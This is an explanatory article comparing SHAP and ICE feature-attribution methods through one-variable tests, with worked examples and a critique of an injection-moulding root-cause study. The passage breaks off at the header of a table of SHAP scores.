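# Testing whether SHAP and ICE find the input that caused a deviation, by changing one input at a time

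## The one-variable test and the two methods

Feature attribution explains a single output of a predictive model by giving each input a score, meant to measure how much that input contributed to the output. Two methods engineers use are SHAP, which borrows a rule for dividing payoffs from game theory, and individual conditional expectation (ICE), which traces how the output changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The two methods can disagree about the same output, and for at least one kind of question, a simple experiment can show which is right.

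Injection moulding is a typical case. The machine melts plastic and presses it into a mould. Every part should weigh the same, but the latest one is too light. The operator controls six settings: injection speed, cooling time, packing pressure, packing time, mould temperature and melt temperature. A model trained on earlier parts predicts the weight from these settings, and it predicts the low weight correctly. The operator needs to know which setting made the part too light. Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on this problem in *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*. SHAP identified different settings for different parts, while the ICE-based ranking always put packing time first.

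### Supplying a right answer

There is rarely a known correct answer against which to check explanations of such models. If engineers could read each setting's contribution off the model, they would not need an attribution method. Instead, they usually judge whether an explanation is plausible. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, gave production planners both kinds of explanation for a neural network that predicted whether a part would pass inspection. They measured the network's accuracy with standard statistics, but only discussed the explanations because they had nothing to measure them against. Anomaly detection, where a program flags unusual data and an engineer wants to know which reading is at fault, has the same problem. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, note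 that nobody usually knows which readings are faulty in real anomalies. They had to construct a substitute answer by comparing whole groups of normal and anomalous examples.

A one-variable test avoids the problem by creating the deviation on purpose. The experimenter picks a reference setting, a set of input values that gives the expected output, and changes only one input. The deviation is the difference between the new output and the expected one. The experimenter then runs the attribution method on the new output and checks whether it ranks the changed input first.

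John Stuart Mill called the reasoning behind the one-variable test the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If something happens in one case but not in another, and the two cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Cases this closely matched are rare in nature, but a trained model can produce them because it is ordinarily a fixed function that returns the same output for the same inputs. When one input is changed, only that change can account for the deviation in the output.

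A trial has a right answer only if the change produces a deviation. If the model's output does not depend on cooling time, for example, changing the cooling time leaves nothing to explain. The right answer also depends on the reference setting. Suppose a part is made with the melt temperature at 260 °C and every other setting at mid-range. The melt temperature accounts for its deviation in a plant that normally runs at 240 °C, but the packing time does in a plant that normally runs at 260 °C with a longer packing time.

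### Models and interactions

A model here is a function *f* that turns *d* inputs, *x*₁ to *x*_d, into one number. It may be a neural network or a random forest (an average over many decision trees). SHAP and ICE both work by feeding the model altered inputs and recording its outputs, so neither requires access to the model's internals.

Attributing a model's output to individual inputs is harder when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes the standard way to write this, which splits *f* into a constant, a term for each single input, a term for each pair, and so on for larger groups. A model with no terms beyond the single inputs is additive, and the effect of each input in it does not depend on the others. If a model has pair terms, part of its output depends jointly on two inputs, and an attribution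 method needs a rule for dividing that part between them.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

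The calculation begins with all inputs absent and adds them one at a time. Each time an input joins, the output changes, and SHAP credits the change to the newcomer. The size of the change may depend on which inputs joined earlier, so SHAP repeats the exercise for every possible order and averages. The score of input *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

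Here *D* is the set of all *d* inputs, *S* is the set of inputs that joined before *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the output with only the inputs in *S* present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*. Six inputs can join in 720 orders but form only 64 sets, so an exact calculation is feasible. With dozens of inputs there are too many sets, so the software uses sampling.

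A model cannot run with inputs missing, so "absent" needs a definition. In practice SHAP fills the gaps from background data, a collection of *n* examples *b*⁽¹⁾ to *b*⁽ⁿ⁾:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\;b^{(h)}_{D\setminus S}\bigr)$$

SHAP runs the model with the actual values of the inputs in *S* and takes all other values from a background example, then averages the outputs over the background examples. If the background is one fixed point, the result is a baseline Shapley value.

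Lundberg and Lee's original definition differs slightly in that it averages only over data that match the known inputs. Asashiba and colleagues point out that this conditional average is hard to estimate, which is why most software uses the simpler formula above. The two versions give the same result when the inputs are statistically independent. When inputs are correlated, the conditional version can give a score to an input that the model never uses, because that input carries information about one the model does use. Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model or true to the data", a phrase from earlier work that Patel (2026) uses in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The simpler formula suits a one-variable test better because the test measures how the function *f* itself responds to a changed input.

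SHAP scores obey an accounting rule that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

The term *v*(∅) is the model's average output over the background data. The rule holds because, in any single order, the successive changes lead from this average to the actual output, so they add up to the difference. Mehdiyev and Fettke explain the method to practitioners the same way, as a division of the gap between the actual prediction and the mean prediction. SHAP therefore measures from the background average, while the operator measures from the reference setting, and these two starting points may give different outputs.

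A product of two inputs shows how SHAP handles an interaction. Let *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂, with the single point (0, 0) as the background and (1, 1) as the example. Whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first leaves the output at 0, because the other is still 0, and whichever changes second raises the output to 1. SHAP averages over both orders, so it attributes one half to each input.

### ICE curves and the ICE spread

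An ICE curve involves less machinery. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, take one example, hold all its inputs but one at their actual values, let the remaining input sweep its range, and plot the model's output along the way. For input *j* the curve is

$$c_j(t)=f(t,\,x_{D\setminus\{j\}})$$

where *t* stands in for the actual value of *x*_j. Each example has its own curve for each input. In an additive model all the curves for one input have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves of different shapes are a sign of interaction.

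Goldstein and colleagues developed these plots because the older partial dependence plot, which averages the curves of all examples into one, can hide an effect. They illustrate this with the process 0.2*x*₁ − 5*x*₂ + 10*x*₂·[*x*₃ ≥ 0] plus noise, where the bracket equals 1 if *x*₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs vary uniformly between −1 and 1. As *x*₂ grows, the output falls steeply for half of the examples and rises just as steeply for the other half, so the average curve is flat, as if *x*₂ had no effect.

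A plot does not rank inputs, and for that one needs a number. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, proposed to measure how far the averaged curve is from flat, using its standard deviation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, apply the same idea to each ICE curve separately. This gives the ICE spread, the standard deviation of the curve over *K* grid values:

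$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(c_j(t_k)-\bar{c}_j\bigr)^2}$$

The bar denotes the curve's mean. Muaz and colleagues divide by the number of grid values, as here, and Palar and colleagues divide by that number minus one. The choice does not affect the ranking as long as every input has the same number of grid values.

In the process from Goldstein and colleagues, the two scores differ. Without the noise, the averaged curve for *x*₂ has a standard deviation of zero, against about 0.12 for *x*₁, so Greenwell's measure ranks the nearly irrelevant *x*₁ higher. The ICE spread of *x*₂ is about 2.9 for every example, which makes it clearly the better measure of sensitivity. Palar and colleagues intended it for that use, and average the spreads over many examples to show an engineer which design variables matter most. Muaz and colleagues use it for a different task, diagnosing a single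 part from the spread of a single example.

### Both methods on one small function

Greenwell and colleagues test their measure on a linear function with two inputs between 0 and 1, which is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+3x_1-5x_2$$

At the reference setting (0.5, 0.5), the output is 0. Raising *x*₁ to 1 while leaving *x*₂ unchanged brings the output to 1.5. The deviation is therefore 1.5, and *x*₁ is the correct cause to identify.

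For SHAP, let the background data have an average of 0.5 in both inputs. With both inputs absent, the average output is 0. With only *x*₁ present it is 1.5, with only *x*₂ present it is 0, and with both present it is 1.5. Whether *x*₁ joins first or second, it adds 1.5, and *x*₂ adds nothing. The scores are therefore 1.5 and 0, and they sum to the output minus the background average, as they should. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for linear models with independent inputs: the score is the input's coefficient times its distance from the background mean, here 3 × (1 − 0.5) and −5 × (0.5 − 0.5). (They print the starting value as the intercept of the function. That holds only if the coefficients times the input means sum to zero. In this example the intercept is 1 and the starting value is 0.)

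On the grid 0, 0.5 and 1, the ICE curve for *x*₁ takes the values −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The curve for *x*₂ takes the values 4, 1.5 and −1, with a standard deviation of 2.04. The ICE spread therefore ranks *x*₂ first, although *x*₂ did not change.

Repeating the exercise with *x*₂ as the changed input gives the second row below.

| Changed input | Output | SHAP, *x*₁ | SHAP, *x*₂ | ICE spread, *x*₁ | ICE spread, *x*₂ |
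|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, from 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| *x*₂, from 0.5 to 1 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | 1.22 | 2.04 |

SHAP identifies the changed input in both trials (inputs are ranked by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign). Each input's ICE spread is the same in both trials, because its curve does not depend on its current value. ICE is right in the second trial only because the changed input happens to have the larger coefficient. SHAP has an advantage here because the background average equals the reference setting, which will not always be true.

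### Scoring many trials

A single trial is weak evidence, so experimenters run many and summarise the changed input's ranks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of trials in which the changed input ranks first. Top-*k* accuracy is the share in which it ranks among the first *k*. Mean reciprocal rank, which Takeishi and Kawahara report, is the average of 1 divided by the changed input's rank, so a trial scores 1 if the input ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/3 if it ranks third.

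None of these numbers means much without knowing what a worthless method would earn. Take a method that returns the same ranking in every trial, whatever the experimenter changed, and suppose that each of the *d* inputs takes its turn as the changed input equally often. The input at the top of the fixed ranking is the right answer in one trial out of *d*, so top-1 accuracy is 1/*d*. By the same count, top-*k* accuracy is *k*/*d*. The changed input occupies each rank from 1 to *d* equally often, so the mean reciprocal rank is

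$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

For two inputs, a constant ranking gives a top-1 accuracy of 50% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75, the same as the ICE spread in the table. For the moulding machine's six settings, it gives 17% and 0.41. One of the datasets that Takeishi and Kawahara use has 59 inputs, and there a constant ranking has a mean reciprocal rank of only about 0.08. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.4 would therefore be respectable on that dataset but no better than the baseline for the moulding machine. Shuffling the inputs at random gives the same results on average as a constant ranking.

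Mean reciprocal rank can also be high for a method that always puts the same input first but orders the rest sensibly. Suppose there are six inputs, and such a method ranks the changed input second whenever it isn't the one always placed first. The reciprocal rank is 1 in one trial out of six and 0.5 in the other five, so the mean is 0.58, but top-1 accuracy is still 17%. Top-1 accuracy is the relevant figure for an operator who acts on the first input in the list, because this method helps them no more than the constant ranking does.

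The baseline also depends on how often each input changes. If the experimenter changes the same input in half of the trials, a method that always names that input reaches 50% accuracy without detecting anything. Calculating accuracy separately for each changed input reveals this failure, because the method scores 100% on that input and 0% on all others.

### Three questions behind the word "cause"

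An operator who asks why a part is too light may want to know which setting differs from its reference value and so accounts for the deviation. A one-variable test checks whether a method answers this question correctly.

The operator may instead want to know which input the weight is most sensitive to, perhaps to correct the weight quickly. This can be a sensible question, and the ICE spread addresses it. Muaz and colleagues concede that adjusting the packing time is "not the wrong move" if the aim is simply to change the weight, but they object that packing time may have had nothing to do with the fault. An operator who compensates for a wrong melt temperature by changing the packing time may restore the weight but spoil some other property of the part. Failing a one-variable test does not make the ICE spread a bad measure of sensitivity, but it shows that sensitivity does not identify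 which input changed.

Finally, the cause of a change in the physical system may not be a setting. *Online high-precision prediction method for injection molding product weight* (2025) attributes fluctuations in weight mainly to the condition of the equipment, variation in the raw material and changes in the environment. If a new batch of plastic flows differently, for example, the parts can come out light even though all six settings are at their reference values. A model that receives only the settings will still predict the expected weight, and no attribution over its inputs can identify the batch as the cause. The study's remedy is to take more measurements, using sensors that monitor the machine and the melt inside the mould.

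Even when the physical cause is among the inputs, the explanation describes the machine only through the model. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that a model fitted to a simulator adds its own assumptions and uncertainty between the inputs and the physical response. The same is true of a model fitted to factory data. Takeishi and Kawahara argue that a rigorous search for the faulty variable requires a physical or causal model of the system, which is often unavailable in practice. A method that passes a one-variable test has identified a change in the model's inputs. Whether that change is also the cause on the factory floor depends on how well the model matches the machine and whether anything outside the model changed at the same time.

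### Stable explanations and correct ones

When no right answer exists, researchers often check whether an explanation is stable, meaning that it stays much the same when they rerun the method or change something that should not matter. Some versions of SHAP sample at random, so two runs on the same example give slightly different scores. If the ranking also changed with every run, an operator could not use it.

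Patel trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, froze it, and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel compared the resulting change in the SHAP scores with the change from rerunning SHAP. In all six versions of the banding, the score for age changed by more than it did between reruns. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. How stable the explanations were therefore depended on whether scores or ranks were compared. Neither comparison shows whether age was ranked correctly.

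A ranking that never changes is perfectly stable, but in a one-variable test the ranking should change from trial to trial, because the input that caused the deviation changes. In the small example above, the ICE spread was identical in both trials and was wrong in one of them.

Checks of numerical fit have a similar limit. SHAP scores must sum to the output minus the background average. Patel reports the error in this sum as a diagnostic but cautions that it does not establish validity. In the first trial above, scores of 0 for *x*₁ and 1.5 for *x*₂ would have met this requirement as well as the correct scores.

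## Injection moulding: six machine settings

Muaz and colleagues, from RWTH Aachen University in Germany and a Hong Kong research centre for industrial AI, ran the one-variable test with data from a real moulding machine and two models that predict part weight. They posted the paper in April 2025, and the *Journal of Manufacturing Processes* published it in July. No correction or published reply seems to have followed.

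### Earlier uses of the two methods in moulding

Engineers had already applied both methods to moulding data, often to learn what matters for the process in general. In *Novel Analysis Methodology of Cavity Pressure Profiles in Injection-Molding Processes* (2021), a neural network predicted part weight from a few marked points on the curve of pressure inside the mould. The time packing ended had the largest SHAP values on average, followed by the pressure at that moment and the time cooling ended, but the error bars of all three overlapped. In *Interpretation of the effect of transient process data* (2023), Gim and Turng applied SHAP to sections of the signals recorded during each cycle, so that engineers would rely less on their own knowledge of the process.

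An average over all parts gives one ranking for the whole process but cannot explain why a particular part is too light, so some engineers turned to ICE. *Rule-based explanations based on ensemble machine learning for detecting sink mark defects* (Obregon, Hong and Jung, 2021) plots ICE curves alongside simplified decision rules to study sink marks, which are shallow dents in the surface of a part. *Advancing towards Zero-Defect Manufacturing in the plastic injection industry* (Soler, Sastre and colleagues, 2023) uses SHAP for the overall picture and ICE for individual parts. Muaz and colleagues objected that the two methods may suggest different causes for the same part, and that nobody had studied which was right.

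### The machine and the 77 combinations

The machine was a Sumitomo (SHI) Demag IntElect with a clamping force of 100 tonnes, and it moulded polypropylene. In each cycle, a screw pushes melted plastic into the mould at the injection speed, then holds it at the packing pressure for the packing time to make up for shrinkage. The part cools for the cooling time before the machine ejects it. The team also recorded pressures and temperatures from the machine's sensors but left them out of the models, so that any cause a method identified would be something an operator can change.

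Each setting took five values:

| Setting | Lowest | Low | Mid | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection speed (cm³/s) | 11.71 | 15.43 | 17.46 | 19.49 | 23.21 |
| Cooling time (s) | 3.79 | 5.08 | 5.79 | 6.49 | 7.79 |
| Packing pressure (bar) | 250 | 346.97 | 400 | 453.03 | 550 |
| Packing time (s) | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.38 | 3.03 |
| Mould temperature (°C) | 30 | 39.7 | 45 | 50.3 | 60 |
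| Melt temperature (°C) | 220 | 232.93 | 240 | 247.07 | 260 |

The team used a central composite design, a standard plan that needed only 77 combinations of settings, compared with 15,625 for every combination of five values. In the 64 factorial combinations, every setting is at its low or high value. In the 12 axial combinations, one setting is at its lowest or highest value and the other five are at mid. The last combination has all six at mid. The machine made 20 parts with each combination, 1,540 in total.

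Only the axial combinations change one setting at a time, and there are two of them for each setting. The factorial combinations change all six settings at once, so there is no single correct setting for SHAP or ICE to find.

Muaz and colleagues describe the design as face-centred, with an axial distance of 1, which is almost certainly a slip. A face-centred design has only three values per setting, according to *Central Composite Designs (CCD)*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, and this one has five. The axial distance is the size of the changes to one setting at a time relative to the factorial changes, so a distance of 1 would make them equal. For packing pressure, the axial values are 150 bar from the middle and the factorial values 53.03 bar, a ratio of 2.83. The other settings have the same ratio, apart from rounding. NIST lists 2.828 as the usual distance for six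 factors and 64 factorial runs, and calls a design "inscribed" if it fits all five values within fixed limits.

In the design the team ran, the largest changes in the data are those made to one setting at a time. The melt temperature changes by 20 °C when it changes alone, but by only about 7 °C when all the settings change together. The team therefore tested SHAP and ICE only on large, isolated faults. A melt temperature 5 °C too high would be harder to diagnose, because the deviation in weight would be smaller compared with the model's error, but the data contain no part with this fault.

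The order of the runs could also have affected the models, because the team grouped runs with the same mould and melt temperatures to save time. If something else drifted during the runs, such as the condition of the material, the models may have learned its effect as an effect of temperature. NIST recommends returning to the middle setting at intervals to detect such drift. Drift could make the model represent the machine less accurately, but it would not invalidate the comparison of SHAP and ICE, which concerns the model's inputs.

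### Two models of the weight

Muaz and colleagues split the 20 identical runs of each combination of settings into 12 for training (60%), 2 for validation (10%) and 6 for testing (30%). They chose two very different models, a random forest and a small neural network with two hidden layers of eight and four units, so that the result would not depend on one type of model.

The table gives the mean absolute error of both on the test parts. For comparison, it includes ridge regression, a form of linear regression that was among the other models the team tried.

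| Model | Error (g) | Error as share of weight | Error as share of the range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.0037 | 0.031% | 0.79% |
| Neural network | 0.0051 | 0.043% | 1.03% |
| Ridge regression | 0.0056 | 0.048% | 1.14% |

The last column is the most informative because all the parts weighed nearly the same, so even a model that always predicted the average weight would have a small percentage error. The team's error figures imply a typical weight of about 11.8 g and a difference of about 0.49 g between the lightest and heaviest parts.

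Of ten training runs from different random starting points, eight brought the network's error down to between 0.0051 and 0.0078 g. The other two got stuck at about 0.086 g, more than a sixth of the whole range. An explanation of a stuck network would describe a function that fits the machine badly, and Muaz and colleagues warn against trusting explanations of inaccurate models.

The test parts came from the same 77 combinations of settings as the training parts. The low errors therefore show that the models reproduce the weight at these combinations, but they are little evidence of accuracy at others. This is not a problem for the part being diagnosed, because its combination is in the training data. But SHAP and ICE also run the model on mixtures of settings, most of which the machine never ran. For example, when ICE varies the packing time of a part made at 260 °C, every point on the curve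 except the one at 2.03 seconds is an untested prediction.

### From scores to a ranking

Muaz and colleagues took the mid values as the reference and assumed, by convention, that these values give the ideal weight. This is convenient because each axial combination then differs from the reference in exactly one setting, and they consider it obvious in such a case that this setting caused the deviation.

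The choice also suits SHAP, because background data drawn evenly from all 77 combinations would be centred on the reference setting. The design is symmetric, so each setting averages to its mid value across those combinations.

For SHAP, the team used a version based on permutations, which are the orders in which inputs are added, and ranked the settings by the absolute value of their scores. For ICE, they used the ICE spread, noting that the difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve would have given the same overall result. They then rescaled both sets of scores so that 1 is the highest impact and 0 the lowest, and plotted them side by side for every part.

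### Which setting came first

The ICE spread ranked packing time first for every part, in both models. SHAP ranked packing time first only when packing time had changed. In the neural network, SHAP ranked the changed setting first for all six settings. In the random forest, it did so for every setting except cooling time.

Muaz and colleagues plot these results but do not calculate a top-1 accuracy, which can be inferred from their description. With two trials per setting, ICE was right in 2 of 12 trials (17%), the same as a method that always ranks the settings in the same order. SHAP was right in all 12 trials with the network and in 10 or 11 with the forest, depending on whether it missed cooling time in both directions or only one.

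The failure on cooling time may be harmless. If cooling time has almost no effect on the forest's prediction, changing it produces almost no deviation to explain, and small errors determine the ranking. The weight would then be about right, so an operator would not be looking for a cause. But if the weight did deviate, SHAP missed a real cause. We would need the size of the predicted deviation to know which is true, but the rescaled scores in the plots do not show it. Muaz and colleagues call the differences between the two models trivial. They suggest that the models may have learned different relationships, and also mention the remaining prediction errors and that only the network received standardised inputs.

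There are 12 different one-variable trials. The plots show more parts than that because each combination of settings appears six times in the test set. Muaz and colleagues describe this repetition as adding statistical rigour, but the model predicts the same weight for all six parts because their settings are identical, and their explanations can differ only through random sampling in SHAP.

The team also repeated the analysis with ten random splits of the data and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the scores. This check is more useful because it shows that the result does not depend on which parts were in the training set. However, it adds no new settings, since every split draws on the same 77 combinations. Averaging can also hide failures, because a setting that ranks first on average may rank second in some splits.

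### Flatness, and the case for adjusting packing time

To test whether the finding holds elsewhere, Muaz and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the flatness of one region of the part. They again treated the mid values as ideal. ICE still ranked packing time first for every part, while the SHAP scores shifted towards whichever setting had changed.

Only the measured property was new in this test, which Muaz and colleagues present as validation in another setup. The product and the plan of settings were the same. The test shows that the constant answer from ICE is not limited to weight. A different machine, mould or plastic, where another setting might dominate, would have been a stronger test of the claim that SHAP is the better choice for injection moulding in general.

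ICE did identify a setting that can correct the weight. The forest predicts that changing the packing time from its lowest to its highest value, with the other settings at mid, changes the weight by 0.49 g. That is about the full range of weights in the data, so an operator could probably bring most of these parts back to the expected weight by adjusting the packing time. Muaz and colleagues accept this but object that such a correction could spoil another property of the part. They did not test this objection, and they leave the diagnosis of several properties at once to later work. They could have tested it directly by correcting the weight through the packing time and then checking the flatness model's prediction.

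### How strong are the interactions?

Muaz and colleagues attribute the success of SHAP to interactions between the settings, so they first set out to show that interactions exist. Their main tool is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence, the average of many ICE curves. For two inputs *j* and *k* it is

$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i}\bigl[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-F_j(x_{ij})-F_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_{i}F_{jk}^2(x_{ij},x_{ik})}$$

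Here *F*_j and *F*_k are the average effects of each input alone, *F*_jk is the average effect of the pair, and the sums run over the examples *i* in the data. All three functions are shifted to have a mean of zero. The numerator measures what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two separate effects. *H* is 0 if the inputs do not interact and 1 if they affect the output only through their interaction.

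For example, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Then *H* is 0 for *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 1 for *x*₁*x*₂. For *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, the interaction makes up a third of the variance, so *H*² is 1/3 and *H* is about 0.58.

A related version measures how much one input interacts with all the others together. Muaz and colleagues calculated it for the random forest, using 100 parts chosen at random from the test set. Every setting showed some interaction, and melt temperature and packing time showed the most.

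*H* can be above zero even if the settings do not interact on the machine. Friedman and Popescu point out that a fitted model can contain interactions that the real process lacks. Strong correlation between the inputs can produce them, but Muaz and colleagues can rule this out because their design makes all the correlations zero. Chance variation in the data can also produce them. Friedman and Popescu therefore recommend estimating how large *H* would be without interactions. The analyst fits an additive model, adds its shuffled errors to its predictions to create artificial data, trains the full model on these data and calculates *H* again. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the original *H* with the resulting values. Muaz and colleagues report no such comparison.

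The H-statistic can also mislead about which inputs interact. Greenwell and colleagues tested the pairwise version on a simulated problem with ten inputs and a single true interaction. It missed that interaction, and the two pairs it ranked highest consisted only of inputs that had no effect. The pairwise version divides by the variation due to the pair itself, so it can be large for two inputs that hardly matter. The version that Muaz and colleagues plotted divides by the variation of the whole output, which makes this error less likely.

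As further evidence, the team compared predictions at different melt temperatures. Raising the packing time from 1.03 to 3.03 seconds changes the predicted weight by 0.49 g at 240 °C but by only 0.25 g at 247 °C. The machine ran these two packing times only at 240 °C. At 247 °C, the data contain only packing times of 1.67 and 2.38 seconds, so the 0.25 g figure, and with it the apparent strong interaction, depends on the forest's predictions for combinations that nobody tried.

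A random forest can produce such a difference even if the settings do not interact. Suppose the weight rises steadily with packing time, by 0.49 g over the two seconds, at every melt temperature. Parts made at 1.67 and 2.38 seconds would then differ by about 0.17 g. Once a decision tree has separated the 247 °C parts from the rest, that branch contains only these two packing times. It predicts the same weight at 1.03 seconds as at 1.67, and the same at 3.03 as at 2.38, so its prediction changes by only 0.17 g over the full two seconds. A tree that separates the extreme packing times first can predict the full 0.49 g change. The forest averages both kinds of tree and could easily predict a change of 0.25 g.

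This reading also fits the finding that packing time had its largest effect at a melt temperature of 240 °C, in the middle of the range the team compared. If the effect steadily grew or shrank as melt temperature rose, it would be largest at one end.

The team's other example has the same weakness. Raising the packing pressure from 347 to 453 bar changes the predicted weight by 0.12 g at 220 °C and by 0.05 g at 247 °C, but every run at 220 °C used a pressure of 400 bar.

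Interactions between the settings seem to account for little of the variation in weight. Ridge regression is additive unless the analyst supplies interaction terms, and Muaz and colleagues mention none, yet the ridge regression's error was only 0.0005 g larger than the neural network's. The settings may well still interact, since packing and temperature both affect how much plastic ends up in the mould.

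### Interactions as the explanation

Muaz and colleagues argue that SHAP finds the right cause because, unlike ICE, it accounts for the contributions of the other settings. They expect the same result on other machines, since settings interact in injection moulding generally.

Interactions cannot fully explain the difference between the two methods. The earlier linear function has no interactions, but SHAP and ICE disagreed on it in the same way because an input's ICE spread does not depend on the input's current value. Muaz and colleagues also write in their conclusion that both methods capture the interactions between the settings, so it is hard to see how interactions could account for the difference.

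## Why the ICE score repeats itself, and when SHAP succeeds

The ICE spread kept ranking packing time first because of how the ICE curve works. The sweeping value *t* replaces the input's current value, which therefore has no effect on the curve. To prove this, take two examples, *x* and *x*′, that differ only in input *j*. Their other inputs agree, so for every *t*

$$c'_j(t)=f(t,\,x'_{D\setminus\{j\}})=f(t,\,x_{D\setminus\{j\}})=c_j(t)$$

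The two curves are identical, so they have the same standard deviation. Changing an input therefore leaves its own ICE spread at its reference value, regardless of the model or the size of the change. Palar and colleagues express the same result by writing an input's spread as a function of the other inputs only.

Any other summary of the curve, such as the difference between its highest and lowest points, also has this property. The proof assumes that both curves use the same grid. If an analyst instead swept each input over a band around its current value, the grid would move with the input and the score could change.

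The scores of the other inputs can change only through interactions. If inputs *j* and *k* do not interact, *f* is the sum of a part without *j* and a part without *k*. Changing *j* then moves every point on the curve of *k* up or down by the same amount, which doesn't change the curve's standard deviation. In an additive model no inputs interact, so each input's ICE spread is the same for every example and the ranking never changes, which is the constant-answer failure.

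The function *f* = 4*a* + *b* shows this failure. Each input can be −1, 0 or 1, and the reference setting is (0, 0). Changing *b* to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. The ICE curve for *a* then takes the values −3, 1 and 5, with a standard deviation of 3.27, and the curve for *b* takes the values −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The ICE spread therefore ranks *a* first, even though only *b* changed. Both standard deviations would be the same if *a* had changed instead, or if neither input had. SHAP, with all nine input combinations as background data, gives 0 to *a* and 1 to *b*.

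### What interactions do to the ICE ranking

Only interactions between inputs can change the ICE ranking, so it stays constant without them. Muaz and colleagues, however, attributed the wrong answers to interactions.

Suppose packing time has the largest spread at the reference setting, and the experimenter changes the melt temperature. The spread of the melt temperature stays the same, so the melt temperature can rank first only if its new value weakens the effect of packing time enough. That never happened in the moulding experiment.

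Adding an interaction to the small function gives *f* = 4*a* + *b* − 4*ab*. The spreads at the reference setting are still 3.27 and 0.82. The four possible one-variable trials now give different rankings:

| Changed input | ICE spread, *a* | ICE spread, *b* | Ranked first | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, from 0 to 1 | 3.27 | 2.45 | *a* | Yes |
| *a*, from 0 to −1 | 3.27 | 4.08 | *b* | No |
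| *b*, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.82 | *b* | Yes |
| *b*, from 0 to −1 | 6.53 | 0.82 | *a* | No |

The ranking is no longer constant, but top-1 accuracy is still 50%, the same as for a constant ranking. When *b* changes to 1, the terms 4*a* and −4*ab* cancel, so *a* has no effect and *b* ranks first. When *b* changes to −1, the same interaction doubles the effect of *a*. A ranking that varies from trial to trial therefore doesn't prove that the ICE spread has detected anything. SHAP, again with all nine combinations as background data, ranks the changed input first in all four trials.

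### What SHAP gives to inputs that did not change

SHAP uses the current value of every input, so it can respond to the change. Whether it ranks the changed input first depends on the scores it gives to the others.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP with many background examples is the average of separate Shapley calculations, each using a single background example. In the trial where *b* changes to 1 in *f* = 4*a* + *b*, *a* scores 4 against the background examples with *a* = −1, because moving from −1 to the actual value of 0 raises the output by 4. It scores 0 against the examples with *a* = 0 and −4 against those with *a* = 1. The average is zero, the right score for an input that did not change, but only because the errors on either side of the reference cancel.

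For additive models it is possible to say exactly when they cancel. Write the model as a constant plus a function *g*_k(*x*_k) for each input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, state that the SHAP score of an input in such a model is its own effect minus the average of that effect. With the reference value *r*_k, an input that did not change gets the score

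$$o_k=g_k(r_k)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=1}^{n}g_k\bigl(b^{(h)}_k\bigr)$$

Call this its offset. It measures how far the input's effect at the reference setting is from its average effect in the background data. The changed input *j* gets Δ + *o*_j, where Δ is the deviation. SHAP therefore ranks the changed input first exactly when

$$|\Delta+o_j|>|o_k|\quad\text{for every other input }k$$

If all the offsets are zero, SHAP passes every trial that produces a deviation. It can fail in two simple ways if an unchanged input has a large offset.

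The first is an off-centre background. The function is still *f* = 4*a* + *b*, but the background data now have a mean of 0.5 for *a* and 0 for *b*. When *b* changes to 1, SHAP gives 4 × (0 − 0.5) = −2 to *a* and 1 to *b*. It ranks *a* first, although *a* is at its reference value.

Curvature can cause the same failure even if the background is centred. Let *f* = 3*a*² + *b*, with all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 as background data. The mean of *a* is 0, but the mean of 3*a*² is 2, so *a* again has an offset of −2. The background examples with *a* = −1 and *a* = 1 each give *a* a score of −3, so their errors don't cancel. When *b* changes to 1, the scores are again −2 for *a* and 1 for *b*.

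The table gives the SHAP scores of *a* and *b*, in that order, for every trial.

| Changed input | 4*a* + *b*, centred background | 4*a* + *b*, mean of *a* is 0.5 | 3*a*² + *b*, centred background |
|---|---|---|---|
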